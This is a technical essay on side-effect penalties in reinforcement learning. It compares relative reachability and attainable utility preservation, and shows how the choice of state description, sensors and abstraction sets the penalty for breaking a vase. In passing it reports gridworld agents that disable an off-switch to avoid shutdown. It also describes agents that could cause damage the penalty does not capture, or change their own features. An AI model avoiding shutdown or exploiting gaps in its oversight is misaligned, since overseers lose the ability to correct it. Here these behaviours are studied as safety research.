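The main experimental evidence for random functions comes from *Conservative Agency*, in which Turner and colleagues tested them in five gridworlds. In each trial they drew 30 auxiliary reward functions, each with an independent number between 0 and 1 for every state. The discount factor was 0.996 and the strength of the penalty, λ, was 0.67. One version of the agent learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000. Another planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, and took its estimates of the auxiliary values from the first. Each world has its own side effect:

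- **Options**: pushing a crate into a corner, as in the Box world.
- **Damage**: bumping into a person who paces back and forth.
- **Correction**: disabling an off-switch before it ends the episode.
- **Offset**: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back.
- **Interference**: stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each world.

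| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards, planning | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Random rewards, trial and error | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Relative reachability failed in Correction because it counts only losses, and avoiding shutdown is a gain. It failed in Offset because of its inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also counted gains. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether random functions are better goals than single states.

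They also varied the number of functions and found that five were enough. They argued that attainable values must therefore be correlated, because if the values for different reward functions were unrelated, a designer would expect to draw an enormous number of functions before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

The small number of states may explain this more simply in Options. As in the Box world, there are at most 240 states, and at most 15 once the crate is stuck in the corner. If both numbers are at these limits, there is a 94 per cent chance that a random function's best state becomes unreachable, and the chance that the best states of all five functions remain reachable is about one in a million. So attainable values do fall together, as Turner and colleagues say, but this is because the crate in the corner puts most of this small world out of reach. We can infer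 little from this result about damage that leaves thousands of states available.

The size of the penalty fits this explanation. By the formula above, the penalty for the corner is 1/16 − 1/241 ≈ 0.058, or 0.039 after multiplying by λ. An extra step on the way to the goal reduces the return by about 0.004, so a detour of up to nine steps reduces it by less than the penalty does.

Adding ten grains of dust that the agent can put back gives 245,760 states with the crate free and 15,360 with it in the corner, and the penalty for the corner falls to about 0.00006. The designer can't make up for this by raising λ. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can earn no reward under any auxiliary function, so its reward for finishing is 1 − λ. As Turner and colleagues observed, an agent with λ above 1 never finishes the task. With λ at most 1, pushing the crate into the corner reduces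 the agent's reward by far less than taking a single extra step would, so the agent would push it there.

This is only a calculation under simple assumptions, and Turner and colleagues didn't test a world of this kind in *Conservative Agency*. Turner's thesis also covers SafeLife, a far larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life. But the calculation shows why success in small worlds doesn't automatically carry over to more detailed ones.

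### When similar states have similar rewards

The vase counts for so little because each state has its own independent reward. Suppose instead that the reward is the average of two random numbers between 0 and 1, one shared by all states with the vase in the same condition and one particular to each state. With 1,000 arrangements of dust for each condition, the agent can almost always find an arrangement whose own number is close to 1. Breaking the vase lowers the expected best shared number from 2/3 to 1/2, which lowers the attainable reward by half as much, or 0.083. Permanently disturbing a grain of dust lowers it by about 0.0005. The vase then counts more than 160 times as much as the grain, and adding more dust doesn't make it count for less.

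This works because someone chose to make the shared number depend on the vase. If it depended on the position of one grain of dust, the penalty would protect that grain instead. The number of shared values also matters. If a room has twenty objects that can each be whole or broken, and every combination has its own shared number, there are 1,048,576 combinations and the penalty for breaking one object is less than a millionth. The other nineteen objects then dilute the penalty for breaking the vase, as the dust did before.

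Research on zero-shot reinforcement learning treats such choices more exactly. It aims to build agents that can perform a new task from a description of its reward function, without further learning, so researchers must choose a distribution of reward functions to prepare for. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) defines three. In the white-noise model, every state has an independent, normally distributed reward. In the goal-reaching model, a single random state has a reward. In the scattered model, several random states have rewards of random size and sign. None of the three gives similar rewards to neighbouring states.

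All three depend on ρ(s), the share of the training data in which state s occurs. The goal-reaching model picks a goal with probability ρ(s) and sets its reward to 1/ρ(s). A macrostate with many rare microstates therefore isn't picked more often, but its goals have larger rewards. The two factors cancel in the average over all goals, so every state has the same weight, as in relative reachability.

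In the white-noise model, the reward of a state has variance 1/ρ(s). If a designer splits one state into 1,000 equally common copies, each copy's reward has 1,000 times the variance, but the average over the copies has the same variance as the original reward. An agent that can decide what happens to the vase but not where the dust lies receives the average reward over many dust arrangements, so under white noise the importance of the vase doesn't depend on how finely the state records the dust. But with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the penalty for breaking the vase falls from 0.167 to about 0.005 when there are 1,000 arrangements. In either model, an agent that can also place the dust will still look for the best arrangement.

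Ollivier then asks which features of a reward function are most useful to store, assuming that the agent stays close to a reference policy that keeps returning to every state. In a deterministic environment with γ near 1, the most useful features for all three models are large-scale variations in reward, meaning differences between regions that are far apart. This gives Turner's view some support, since the environment supplies a structure that the random rewards lack. Differences in air that mixes within seconds would mostly average out, but differences in dust that settles for years would not, because the dust divides the states into distant regions much as a broken vase does.

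A designer can also build similarity into the rewards directly. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, adds a distribution called the Dirichlet prior, which makes a reward function f less probable the larger this quantity is:

E[(f(sₜ) − f(sₜ₊₁))²] + α · E[f(s)²]

Here sₜ and sₜ₊₁ are successive states in the data, and α is a small positive number. So states that often follow one another tend to have similar rewards.

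In a world with only two equally common states, let c be the share of recorded steps that switch between them. The difference between their rewards then has variance 1/(c + α/4). With α = 0.1 and a switch at every second step, as for dust that is always moving, the standard deviation is 1.4. With one switch in a thousand steps, as for a vase that somebody occasionally breaks and replaces, it is 6.2. This prior gives more weight to rarer changes, so the vase counts for more than the dust as long as vases break less often than dust moves. The dust would count for more in a room where it settles once and somebody replaces the vase every day.

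Independent rewards are still used. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) describes a generator of artificial training environments. In most of them, states are points in space and actions lead to nearby points, so neighbouring states are related. The generator still decides separately for each state-action pair whether the reward is positive or negative.

A random reward function can contain no information about what people want and still give similar rewards to similar states. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a random reward function "uninformed" if it contains no information about the environment or the true reward, and gives a neural network with random initial weights as an example. Such a network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so two images that differ by one speck of dust will receive nearly the same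 reward. But breaking a small vase in the corner of an image may also change only a few pixels, and so may barely change the reward. Ollivier notes that it is unclear how much the choice of network affects the results when researchers use random networks to generate tasks.

A different approach is to draw the functions from what the designer might turn out to want. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat the distribution over reward functions as the designer's own uncertainty. They assume that the designer could specify their preferences completely given enough time, but doesn't know beforehand which specification will turn out to be right. They use this distribution to define catastrophes, and they count a robot that knocks over a vase as harmful but hardly catastrophic. In a side-effect penalty, the same distribution would let a designer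 who is sure that dust doesn't matter leave dust out of every function drawn. However, the designer would have to supply that knowledge, and drawing an independent number for every state was meant to make that unnecessary.

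## How the state description sets the size of the penalty

Every penalty discussed so far starts from a list of states, or from random numbers assigned to the states on that list. None of the methods includes a rule for drawing up the list, and a different list for the same room gives a different penalty for the same broken vase.

### One vase under five descriptions

Suppose a vase can be intact in *a* ways and broken in *b* ways. The ways of being intact might be colours, which the agent can change with a pot of paint. The ways of being broken might be arrangements of shards, which it can change with a broom. Nobody can mend the vase. Before the vase breaks, the agent can reach all a + b states, and afterwards it can reach only the b broken ones. If the vase would have stayed intact without the agent, the undiscounted relative reachability penalty for breaking it is

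a/(a + b)

With random reward functions, the penalty depends on the same two numbers. Under the assumptions of the last section (independent rewards between 0 and 1, and γ close to 1), breaking the vase lowers the expected best reward by a/((b + 1)(a + b + 1)).

| What the description records | a | b | Relative reachability | Loss under random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only whether the vase is intact | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
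| also whether an intact vase is green or blue | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
| ten colours of intact vase | 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.417 |
| 99 arrangements of shards | 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| ten colours and 99 arrangements | 10 | 99 | 0.092 | 0.0009 |

The vase, the paint and the fall are the same in every row. A designer can set the relative reachability penalty to any fraction p/q between 0 and 1 by listing p ways for the vase to be intact and q − p ways for it to be broken. A description that leaves out the vase's condition gives a penalty of 0.

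Extra detail doesn't change the penalty if it applies equally to intact and broken states. If the description also records the colour of the shards, and the agent can repaint them, there are ten intact states and ten broken ones, and the penalty is 0.5 again. But descriptions are often uneven. A shop's catalogue lists vases by colour and has no entry for shards, while a physics simulation may store an intact vase as one object and a broken one as hundreds. An agent that took its states from the catalogue would give breaking the vase close to the maximum penalty, while one that took them from the simulation would give it almost none.

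The description can also decide which of two harms the agent prefers. Suppose a robot must break either a vase or a lamp to cross a room. If its description has one intact state and nine broken states for the vase, and nine intact states and one broken state for the lamp, the penalty is 0.1 for the vase and 0.9 for the lamp, so the robot breaks the vase. If the designer had swapped these state counts, the robot would break the lamp. The coefficient β multiplies both penalties, so it can't reverse the choice.

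The list may change without anyone deciding to change it. Lindner and colleagues repeat advice from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to keep the description coarse. For example, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop should work with broad groups of customers and not model each one. But Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own features to better predict the consequences of its actions, and its designers would then have no control over the granularity. In the table, a system that learns to predict where the shards will land moves from the first row to the fourth. Its penalty for breaking the vase falls from 0.5 to 0.01, although the formula stays the same.

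### Krakovna's test for a good measure

Turner had claimed that attainable utility preservation doesn't depend on how the agent represents the world. Krakovna said that she did not understand this claim, and in 2019, after Rohin Shah had explained his reading of it, she worked out on LessWrong when it would be true. She began with a chain of descriptions in which each is a function of the one before:

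1. the physical configuration of the world, down to the quarks (the microstate)
2. the agent's observation, such as the pixels of a camera image
3. the state representation, which groups observations into macrostates
4. a set of features, which splits each macrostate into separate properties, such as the condition of the vase and the position of the door.

Each step can discard information that no later step can recover. The penalty uses macrostates, so it depends on how the designer or the learning algorithm grouped the underlying states.

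A measure that gave the same penalty under every possible grouping would be useless. One grouping puts all observations into a single macrostate, where nothing ever changes, so the penalty would have to be 0 under all of them. Krakovna therefore restricted the test to groupings, or state representations, that are compatible with a true reward function, which she assumed captures human preferences exactly. A representation is compatible if any two microstates with different true rewards fall into different macrostates. A measure is representation-invariant if it has the same values under every compatible representation.

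Her example is a person who wants a vase in the room and doesn't mind its colour. The coarsest compatible representation has one macrostate for rooms with a vase and one for rooms without. A finer one distinguishes green vases from blue ones. An auxiliary reward function that assigns 1 to a vase in the coarse representation translates into one that assigns 1 to a vase of either colour in the finer one, so attainable utility is the same in both. But if the designer starts from the finer representation and draws rewards at random, green might get 0.9 and blue 0.2. No reward function on the coarse representation can reward the two colours differently, so the penalty changes. If the vase breaks, the penalty in the table is 0.167 for the coarse version and 0.25 for the fine one.

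Plain relative reachability fails the test even if the designer starts with the coarse representation. It takes each macrostate as a goal, so its goals change with the grouping. In the finer representation, "reach a room with a vase" becomes two goals, one for each colour, and the penalty for breaking the vase rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Krakovna repairs this by letting a goal be a set of macrostates. Having a vase then remains a single goal, which the agent achieves by reaching either the green macrostate or the blue one.

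The repair works only if the designer keeps just the sets that correspond to the coarse macrostates. If the designer instead gives equal weight to every non-empty set of macrostates, the penalty still depends on the colours. With one intact and one broken state, there are three sets, and breaking the vase puts one of them out of reach, for a penalty of 1/3. With two intact states and one broken state, there are seven sets, and breaking the vase puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 3/7.

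### The argument as a proof

In a comment, Krakovna concluded that attainable utility and the repaired version of relative reachability are representation-invariant if and only if the designer defines them over the coarsest compatible representation. She used the vases as an example.

Let r(x) be the true reward of a microstate x, and let φ(x) be its macrostate under a representation φ. If φ is compatible, φ(x) = φ(y) implies r(x) = r(y). The coarsest compatible representation, C, merges two microstates exactly when their true rewards are equal.

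1. Every compatible φ subdivides C. If φ(x) = φ(y), then r(x) = r(y), and so C(x) = C(y). There is therefore a function h that takes each macrostate of φ to the macrostate of C that contains it, with h(φ(x)) = C(x).
2. Let g be any goal defined on C, written as a reward function. Its translation into φ is the function that pays g(h(m)) in macrostate m. In microstate x it pays g(h(φ(x))) = g(C(x)), so both versions of the goal pay the same in every physical situation.
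3. If the agent has the same policies available, the best total reward it can obtain for g is then also the same. This holds for every goal and for both the present state and the baseline, so the penalty Σ w · f(V(b) − V(s)) is the same as well, provided each goal keeps its weight.

In relative reachability, the goal g gives a reward of 1 for reaching one macrostate of C. That macrostate may consist of several smaller ones in φ, so goals have to be sets of macrostates.

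The third step relies on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the agent can follow the same policies under both representations. An agent that can't tell green from blue cannot follow the policy "repaint the vase if it is green". The second is that attainable values can be calculated correctly, and C alone may not be detailed enough for this. A vase on a table and a vase about to fall off a conveyor belt can have the same current reward, so C merges them, although only the first will still be intact tomorrow. The agent needs a more detailed description to predict what will happen, and can use C only to define its goals.

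The "only if" half of the result is looser. The penalty is sure to stay the same if no goal distinguishes microstates that C merges. A designer can meet this condition even in a fine representation, by giving green and blue vases equal reward in every auxiliary function. Without the condition, the penalty may still stay the same by coincidence, as it did for dust that the agent can put back, where the undiscounted penalty for breaking the vase was 0.5 with or without the dust.

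### What the test requires

To find C, the designer needs the true reward function. Krakovna explained what follows from this in another discussion, using Armstrong's example of a robot that can kick a bucket of water into a pool, where the water may be ordinary or may have sentimental value for someone. A penalty that uses no information about human preferences isn't guaranteed to have a representation that separates these cases, and may be the same for both. Turner called this a cogent summary but saw a deeper disagreement about what a penalty needs to do. He had already told Armstrong that a reasonably far-sighted robot would walk around the bucket. Armstrong answered that in some situations the robot has to kick the bucket or do something equivalent, and that an agent which avoids every action that could do great harm under some utility function will not act at all.

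Even a designer who knew C would have to choose the weights. Suppose somebody values a green vase at 1, a blue one at 0.999 and a broken one at 0. C then has three macrostates, and with one equally weighted goal for each, the penalty for breaking the vase is 2/3. If the same person becomes exactly indifferent between the colours, the penalty falls to 1/2. With ten colours and ten barely different values, it is 10/11. C leaves out distinctions that people don't care about at all, but with equal weights, a distinction they hardly care about counts as much as the difference between a whole vase and a broken one.

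### An older form of the problem

Philosophers know this difficulty from the principle of indifference, John Maynard Keynes's name for the rule that alternatives are equally probable if we know of no reason to expect one more than another. The future-task reward applies this principle when it sets F(i) = 1/|S|, because F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Listing ten colours of intact vase and one broken state therefore amounts to assuming a probability of 10/11 that the next task will require an intact vase.

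In *Indifference*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen describes a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If equal ranges of length are equally probable, the probability that a cube's edge is shorter than 1 cm is 1/2. If equal ranges of face area are equally probable, it is 1/4, because the faces have areas of up to 4 cm² and those of the small cubes are below 1 cm². By volume, which goes up to 8 cm³, it is 1/8. Van Fraassen credits the systematic study of such paradoxes to Joseph Bertrand, who asked in 1889 how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

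Van Fraassen objects to the principle of indifference on the grounds that problems that are essentially the same must have essentially the same solution. Krakovna's test applies the same requirement to penalties, and she meets it by letting human preferences choose the partition. But both the principle of indifference and equal weights were supposed to work without such information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes a related charge of circularity against Pierre-Simon Laplace, who defined probability by counting "equally possible" cases, a phrase that seems to make sense only if it means "equally probable". Equal weights for states similarly assume that the designer has already divided the world into states that matter equally.

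Somebody could measure the factory's cubes to find out which answer is right. Similarly, if the weights are probabilities of future tasks, somebody could estimate them by recording the tasks that people give a robot. But if the weights express how much each goal matters, the comparison no longer applies, because there is no frequency to measure.

### Turner's objection to world states

Turner thought a good impact measure should not depend on any particular way of representing the world. He listed this property in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the forum post in which he proposed attainable utility preservation, and counted his method as having it. Relative reachability, he wrote, would need a sensible representation of world states and a perfect way of measuring distances between them. The method in the post does not use world states. Its utility functions score histories of the agent's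 own actions and observations, and in the ideal version the penalty covers every computable function of this kind.

He developed the objection in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. He asked readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus, first with no idea what anything is made of and then with their usual knowledge. He predicted that the bonus would feel just as important in both cases. A huge change in the state of the world, as in his example of the distant shell, may not matter to us at all, while losing our keys matters even though almost nothing has moved. On this view, an event is important to a person if it changes how well they can get what they want, which usually has little to do with what they think the world is made of.

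This is convincing for people who already have goals. Somebody who wants to spend $20,000 has the same goal whether they think in terms of banknotes or atoms, and the first half of the proof shows this formally. But the penalty uses substitute goals, which somebody has to write down or draw at random, and that requires a vocabulary. In notes to the post, Turner requires that the vocabulary not be "ridiculous", such as one in which everything is a single state, and that it be able to represent what the person cares about. This is close to Krakovna's compatibility condition.

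The size of the penalty also depends on what a robot can observe. Suppose its camera shows only the vase, and each possible image gets an independent random reward. Then a and b count images. A black-and-white camera that shows one kind of intact vase and one kind of broken vase gives a loss of 0.167. A colour camera that distinguishes ten kinds of intact vase, but still one kind of broken vase, gives 0.417, so replacing the camera more than doubles the penalty.

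The experiments in Turner's 2018 post do not test whether the penalty is independent of the representation. He used simple gridworlds, with auxiliary functions that each picked out one state of the board. Krakovna and colleagues note that relative reachability is the special case of attainable utility with one such reward function per state, so the penalty depended on the list of states in the same way. For near-term agents, Turner accepted that the designer would have to supply functions related to whatever the agent should be careful about. For a robot on a factory floor, he suggested functions moderately related to cleaning and pallet-stacking, which require a description in terms of pallets and dirt.

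The penalty in that post also depends on how the agent divides its behaviour into actions. Suppose opening a cupboard raises the attainable value of some goal by 0.2, and closing it lowers the value by 0.2. If the agent does both as one action, the penalty for this goal is 0. If it does them as two actions, the penalty is 0.4. Turner pointed out that a finer division can only raise the total, and found this reassuring because the penalty would not become too lenient. But the same behaviour can still have different penalties.

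One of Turner's suggestions does avoid the problem. The agent could use a single auxiliary function that equals 1 while the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. Describing the vase or the dust in more detail adds no goals to this set, and Krakovna agreed that her worry about air molecules doesn't apply to it. However, breaking a vase doesn't affect whether the agent stays on, so it isn't penalized. Turner would probably accept this, since he considered the popularity of vase examples a symptom of the wrong approach and mainly wanted to prevent agents from gaining dangerous amounts of power. The choice of goals may matter less for that, because power helps with so many of them. But a designer who wants to protect the vase needs at least one goal that involves the vase or something that depends on it.

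Commenters on Turner's 2019 post discussed where the vocabulary should come from. One thought that an AI system would need to understand human values and concepts in detail before it could tell which actions matter to people. Another replied that slightly wrong auxiliary functions should do less damage than a slightly wrong objective, because the agent doesn't try to maximise the auxiliary functions. The table supports this reply for errors like the ten colours, which leave a large penalty for breaking the vase, but not for errors like the 99 arrangements of shards, which almost remove that penalty.

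Another commenter pointed out that people's goals may refer to things that don't exist. Someone who believes in ghosts may want them to be happy, and it is unclear which actions would preserve that person's ability to achieve this goal. The proof doesn't cover such goals because it assumes that every goal assigns a reward to each physical situation.

The most constructive suggestion was that people form concepts because concepts help them get what they value. A person who wants to spend a stack of money may find it fifty steps in front, behind, to the left or to the right. These are four different states, but the person groups them as "money within reach" because a short walk leads from any of them to having the money. Money on the moon and money near Alpha Centauri are both "out of reach", and moving it from one to the other makes no difference to the person. This would explain why people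 describe the world much more coarsely than physicists do. It also means that an agent that doesn't know what the money is for can't tell from its position alone which states belong together.

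## Merging states that differ only in irrelevant detail

A designer who knows which states belong together can group them before computing the penalty, so that each group, or macrostate, counts as one goal. Such a grouping φ is called a state abstraction.

In the dusty room, φ could record only whether the vase is intact. That leaves two macrostates, however many grains there are. The penalty for disturbing a grain is then 0, even if the grain can never go back, and the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5 again. The robot with the box goes around the vase for any β above 0.04, as it did on a bare floor. Merging the 99 arrangements of shards similarly raises the penalty for breaking that vase from 0.01 to 0.5.

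The sheet of waste paper is a harder case. Merging its 99 positions on the desk lowers the penalty for burning it from 0.99 to 0.5, still equal to the penalty for the vase. The designer can reduce it to 0 only by also merging "paper on the desk" with "no paper", which requires knowing that the paper is waste.

### Dust that jams a machine

Even the right person can misjudge which details are irrelevant, because a detail that nobody cares about may affect something they do care about. Suppose a packing machine with clean gears produces a package when someone presses the start button. If dust gets into the gears, nobody can remove it, and pressing the button produces a package half of the time and otherwise jams the machine permanently. A designer who cares only about the package might use two groups, "package" and "no package yet", and ignore the dust.

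But the probability that pressing the button turns "no package yet" into "package" depends on the machine's condition. It is 1 with clean gears, 1/2 with dusty gears and 0 once the machine has jammed. An agent that learned from records in which the gears were clean nine times out of ten, and dusty otherwise, would estimate 0.95 for the whole group. Letting dust into the gears would carry no penalty, because it doesn't move the agent to another group.

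For merged states to have well-defined dynamics, any two states s and s′ in the same group must satisfy

Σ P(u | s, a) = Σ P(u | s′, a)

for every action a and every group C, where P(u | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to u and both sums run over the states u in C. In words, states in one group must have the same probability of moving to each group. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces this condition to "lumpability", which Kemeny and Snell studied in 1960 for Markov chains, random processes whose next state depends only on the present one.

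A designer can repair a grouping that fails the condition. The algorithm in Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* starts from any grouping and finds the coarsest refinement that meets the condition. Here it would split "no package yet" into clean, dusty and jammed, but keep states merged if they differ only in dust elsewhere in the room.

As with the vase about to fall off the conveyor belt, the agent needs the finer grouping only for prediction. With the original two goals, letting dust into the gears lowers the reachability of "package" from 1 to 0.5 and leaves the other at 1, so the penalty is 0.25. If all four groups are goals, the penalty rises to 0.375, and two thirds of it comes from losing the goal of clean gears, which nobody wants for their own sake.

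### One state to stand for each group

Merging could also save computation. Krakovna and colleagues suggested computing the penalty over a set of representative states to make it practical beyond gridworlds. The saving is large, but the result can depend heavily on which state represents each group.

In the room with a vase and ten grains of dust that, once disturbed, stay disturbed, suppose the designer picks two representatives, one with the vase intact and one with it broken, both with every grain still settled. When the agent disturbs a single grain, it can no longer reach either representative, so the penalty rises to its maximum of 1 and breaking the vase afterwards adds nothing. Without merging, the penalty for disturbing that grain was 0.5. If both representatives instead have every grain disturbed, the agent can always reach their dust arrangement, so disturbing a grain adds no penalty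 and breaking the vase adds 0.5.

The choice of representative doesn't matter if reaching any member of a group counts as reaching its representative, but then the agent has to know the groups. Krakovna and colleagues proposed that the agent could learn a set of auxiliary policies for reaching "distinct states". This leaves open when two states are distinct, and a designer might use any of several rules to decide.

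### What the agent cannot see

The simplest way to merge such states is to give the agent coarse sensors. Krakovna considered this in the 2019 discussion of air molecules. If the agent can't see the molecules, it can't distinguish rooms that differ only in their positions, and neither can people. Amodei and colleagues had similarly noted that a spinning fan may count as a constant or constantly changing environment, depending on the representation. A camera with a long exposure would record the same blur at every step, while one with a short exposure would record the blades in a new position each time.

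Krakovna doubted that designers should limit an agent's perception to the human level. People can't always perceive poisonous gas, for example, but they care very much whether it is in the room. An agent without a gas sensor would not be penalized for a leak.

When a sensor is added, the penalty still depends on granularity. Suppose gas can leak into a room but nobody can remove it, and a meter shows its concentration as a whole number from 0 to 99. If a reading of 5 is lethal, a leak that reaches 5 makes five of the hundred readings unreachable, so the penalty is only 0.05. With an alarm that is either silent or sounding, the same leak gives a penalty of 0.5. The alarm works better because its designer knew which concentration is lethal.

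The designer could also let the agent plan with fine sensors and use coarse ones only for the penalty. The agent could then tell which kinds of damage go unpenalised. For example, a robot might know that emptying a gas tank indoors saves a trip outside, and receive no penalty for doing it. Krakovna had a related worry that an agent might deliberately cause hard-to-predict effects if it isn't penalised for them.

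### Equal rewards and equal transitions

Reinforcement learning has a well-studied rule for merging states, called bisimulation. Two states may share a group if every action earns the same reward in both and, as in the condition above, has the same probability of leading to each group from both. The reward function and the dynamics determine which details are irrelevant, so nobody has to know them in advance.

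Bisimulation belongs to a family of five rules that Li, Walsh and Littman set out in 2006. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise them and show which ones are safe for planning. ("MDP" stands for Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment with states, actions and rewards.)

| States share a group if they have | Best plan for the groups is also best in the full environment |
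|---|---|
| equal rewards and equal transitions between groups (bisimulation) | always |
| equal action values under every policy | always |
| equal action values under the best policy | always |
| the same best action, with the same value | always |
| the same best action | not always |

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the order of the rules in the table, from the finest at the top to the coarsest at the bottom. Walsh and colleagues compared the last three in a small grid with two extra variables, a colour and a counter, which the agent could raise at a cost. All three rules dropped the counter, which was irrelevant. The rule based on all action values kept the colour, because the cost of changing the colour depended on what it currently was. The rule based on the best action and its value kept only the agent's two coordinates. The last rule kept only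 one coordinate, and the resulting plan was not the best one.

The difficulty in using bisimulation for a side-effect penalty is choosing the reward function. Suppose we use the task's, which rewards the robot for delivering the box. If a broken vase doesn't slow the robot down, a room with a whole vase and the same room with a broken one have equal rewards and transitions, so bisimulation merges them and the penalty for breaking the vase is 0. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the vase is irrelevant to the task, which is also why bisimulation discards it along with the dust.

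Leaving out the reward doesn't help. If every state has the same reward, a single group containing all states satisfies both conditions, because every action leads back into the group with probability 1. The penalty is then 0 whatever the agent does. Efroni, Misra and colleagues pointed out that states merge in the same way for agents that have not yet found any reward (*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, 2021).

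The designer could instead require equal rewards under every goal that the penalty uses. With one goal per state, the goal for state s gives a reward of 1 in s and 0 in every other state, so no states merge. Independent random rewards have the same effect, because two states almost never get exactly the same reward. Between these extremes, a designer can supply a single reward function that depends only on whether the vase is intact. Bisimulation then gives the two groups we wanted, and would still distinguish states by any dust that could break the vase. Bisimulation is a good way to work out the consequences of a judgment about what matters, but the designer has to make that judgment first.

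Exact equality is also rare. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) noted in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact rules merge nothing in environments where no two situations are exactly alike, and they studied approximate rules. But approximate rules can merge very different states, because small differences add up. Suppose each grain of dust in the gears lowers the chance of a package by 0.1 percentage points, and the designer merges states whose chances differ by at most one point. This groups 0 grains with 10, 10 with 20, and so on up to 1,000, so a machine that always works ends up in the same group as one that never does. Starting a new group at every tenth grain avoids this, but then nine grains add no penalty and the tenth adds a large one.

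### How well networks learn to merge

Large environments have too many states to list, so researchers train neural networks to map observations to compact representations. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, trained one to keep the information needed to predict the reward and its own next representation. A second network predicts the next representation from the full history. When the second network predicts better, the first has discarded useful information, and training pushes the first to keep it. The method had the highest average score on the Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks with strong visual distractions. It also worked for a swimming robot with 100 links and observations of 401 numbers.

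Freed and colleagues note that keeping every history separate is also a valid bisimulation, so their guarantees don't imply that the network drops distractions. The pressure to drop them comes from the representation's limited capacity, so an agent with a larger representation might keep more of them.

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a related approach, using five methods that train a network so that the distance between two representations reflects how differently the two states behave. In theory, the exact distance is zero between observations that differ only in irrelevant noise, but the methods have to approximate it. Luo and colleagues ran them on 370 combinations of task and noise, and measured how much closer together a network places two observations of the same underlying state than two unrelated ones. Networks trained on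 the distance alone filtered out some noise, but less than networks trained to predict their own next representation. Among the tasks with camera images, independent random noise in each background pixel was the hardest distraction, harder than natural video. This is discouraging for a penalty that should ignore exact pixel values.

These tests also use the task's reward to decide what counts as a distraction. Freed and colleagues motivate their method with a self-driving car that has to track the road and the traffic but not the leaves on nearby trees. If a robot is rewarded only for delivering a box, the vase counts as a distraction too, so networks that score better on these tests would be better at ignoring it.

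Different training methods can group states differently even when the reward is the same. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks to solve a maze, using the same architecture except for the output layers. One learned the values of actions and came to represent positions alike when they were symmetrical in the maze. The other adjusted its policy directly and came to represent positions alike when they had the same best action. Only 2.4 per cent of pairs of positions were symmetrical, while 30 per cent shared a best action. A designer who took the groups from a trained network would therefore get a different list of goals, and a different penalty, depending on the learning algorithm.

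Echchahed and Castro (2025) warn in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when rewards are sparse, methods based on these distances can become unstable or give all states nearly the same representation. One remedy they describe replaces the reward comparison with a measure of what the agent can control.

### What the agent cannot influence

That suggests a rule which needs no reward at all: drop whatever the agent's actions don't affect. Efroni and colleagues illustrate it with an agent walking beside a pond in a park. Its camera shows its own position on the path, but also ducks, ripples and changes in the light. They split the state into an endogenous part s, which the agent can influence, and an exogenous part ξ, which it can't, and assume that

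P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(ξ′ | ξ)

The ducks move independently of the agent and don't affect its position. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar split between controllable and uncontrollable variables so that agents can learn from less experience.

For our penalty, the rule removes dust that drifts on its own, but such dust did little harm. If a draught keeps blowing ten grains around, every arrangement eventually comes up whether the vase is whole or not, and the undiscounted penalty for breaking the vase is still 0.5. If the grains lie sealed under glass instead, the agent can never reach 1,023 of the 1,024 arrangements. Every penalty in the room is then 1,024 times smaller, which a larger β offsets exactly. The dust that gave the careful route a larger penalty than breaking the vase was dust the robot stirred up itself, which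 the rule keeps because it is endogenous.

How an algorithm learns the split also matters. A common method, inverse dynamics, trains a network to predict the agent's action from the observations before and after it. The network can discard the ducks, because they carry no information about the action. But Efroni and colleagues showed that it can also discard things the agent does control. In the room with the vase, the robot's positions before and after a step are enough to tell which way it moved, so the network may discard the information about whether the vase is whole.

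Their own algorithm uses longer sequences of actions. It tries to predict from a single observation which sequence led to it, and merges two sequences if it cannot tell their results apart. If a robot knocks over the vase on its way to the far wall, the room ends up different than if it had gone around, so the vase stays in the description. But a trail in the dust also records the robot's path. If each step disturbed a new grain, the algorithm could tell the two routes apart even without a vase.

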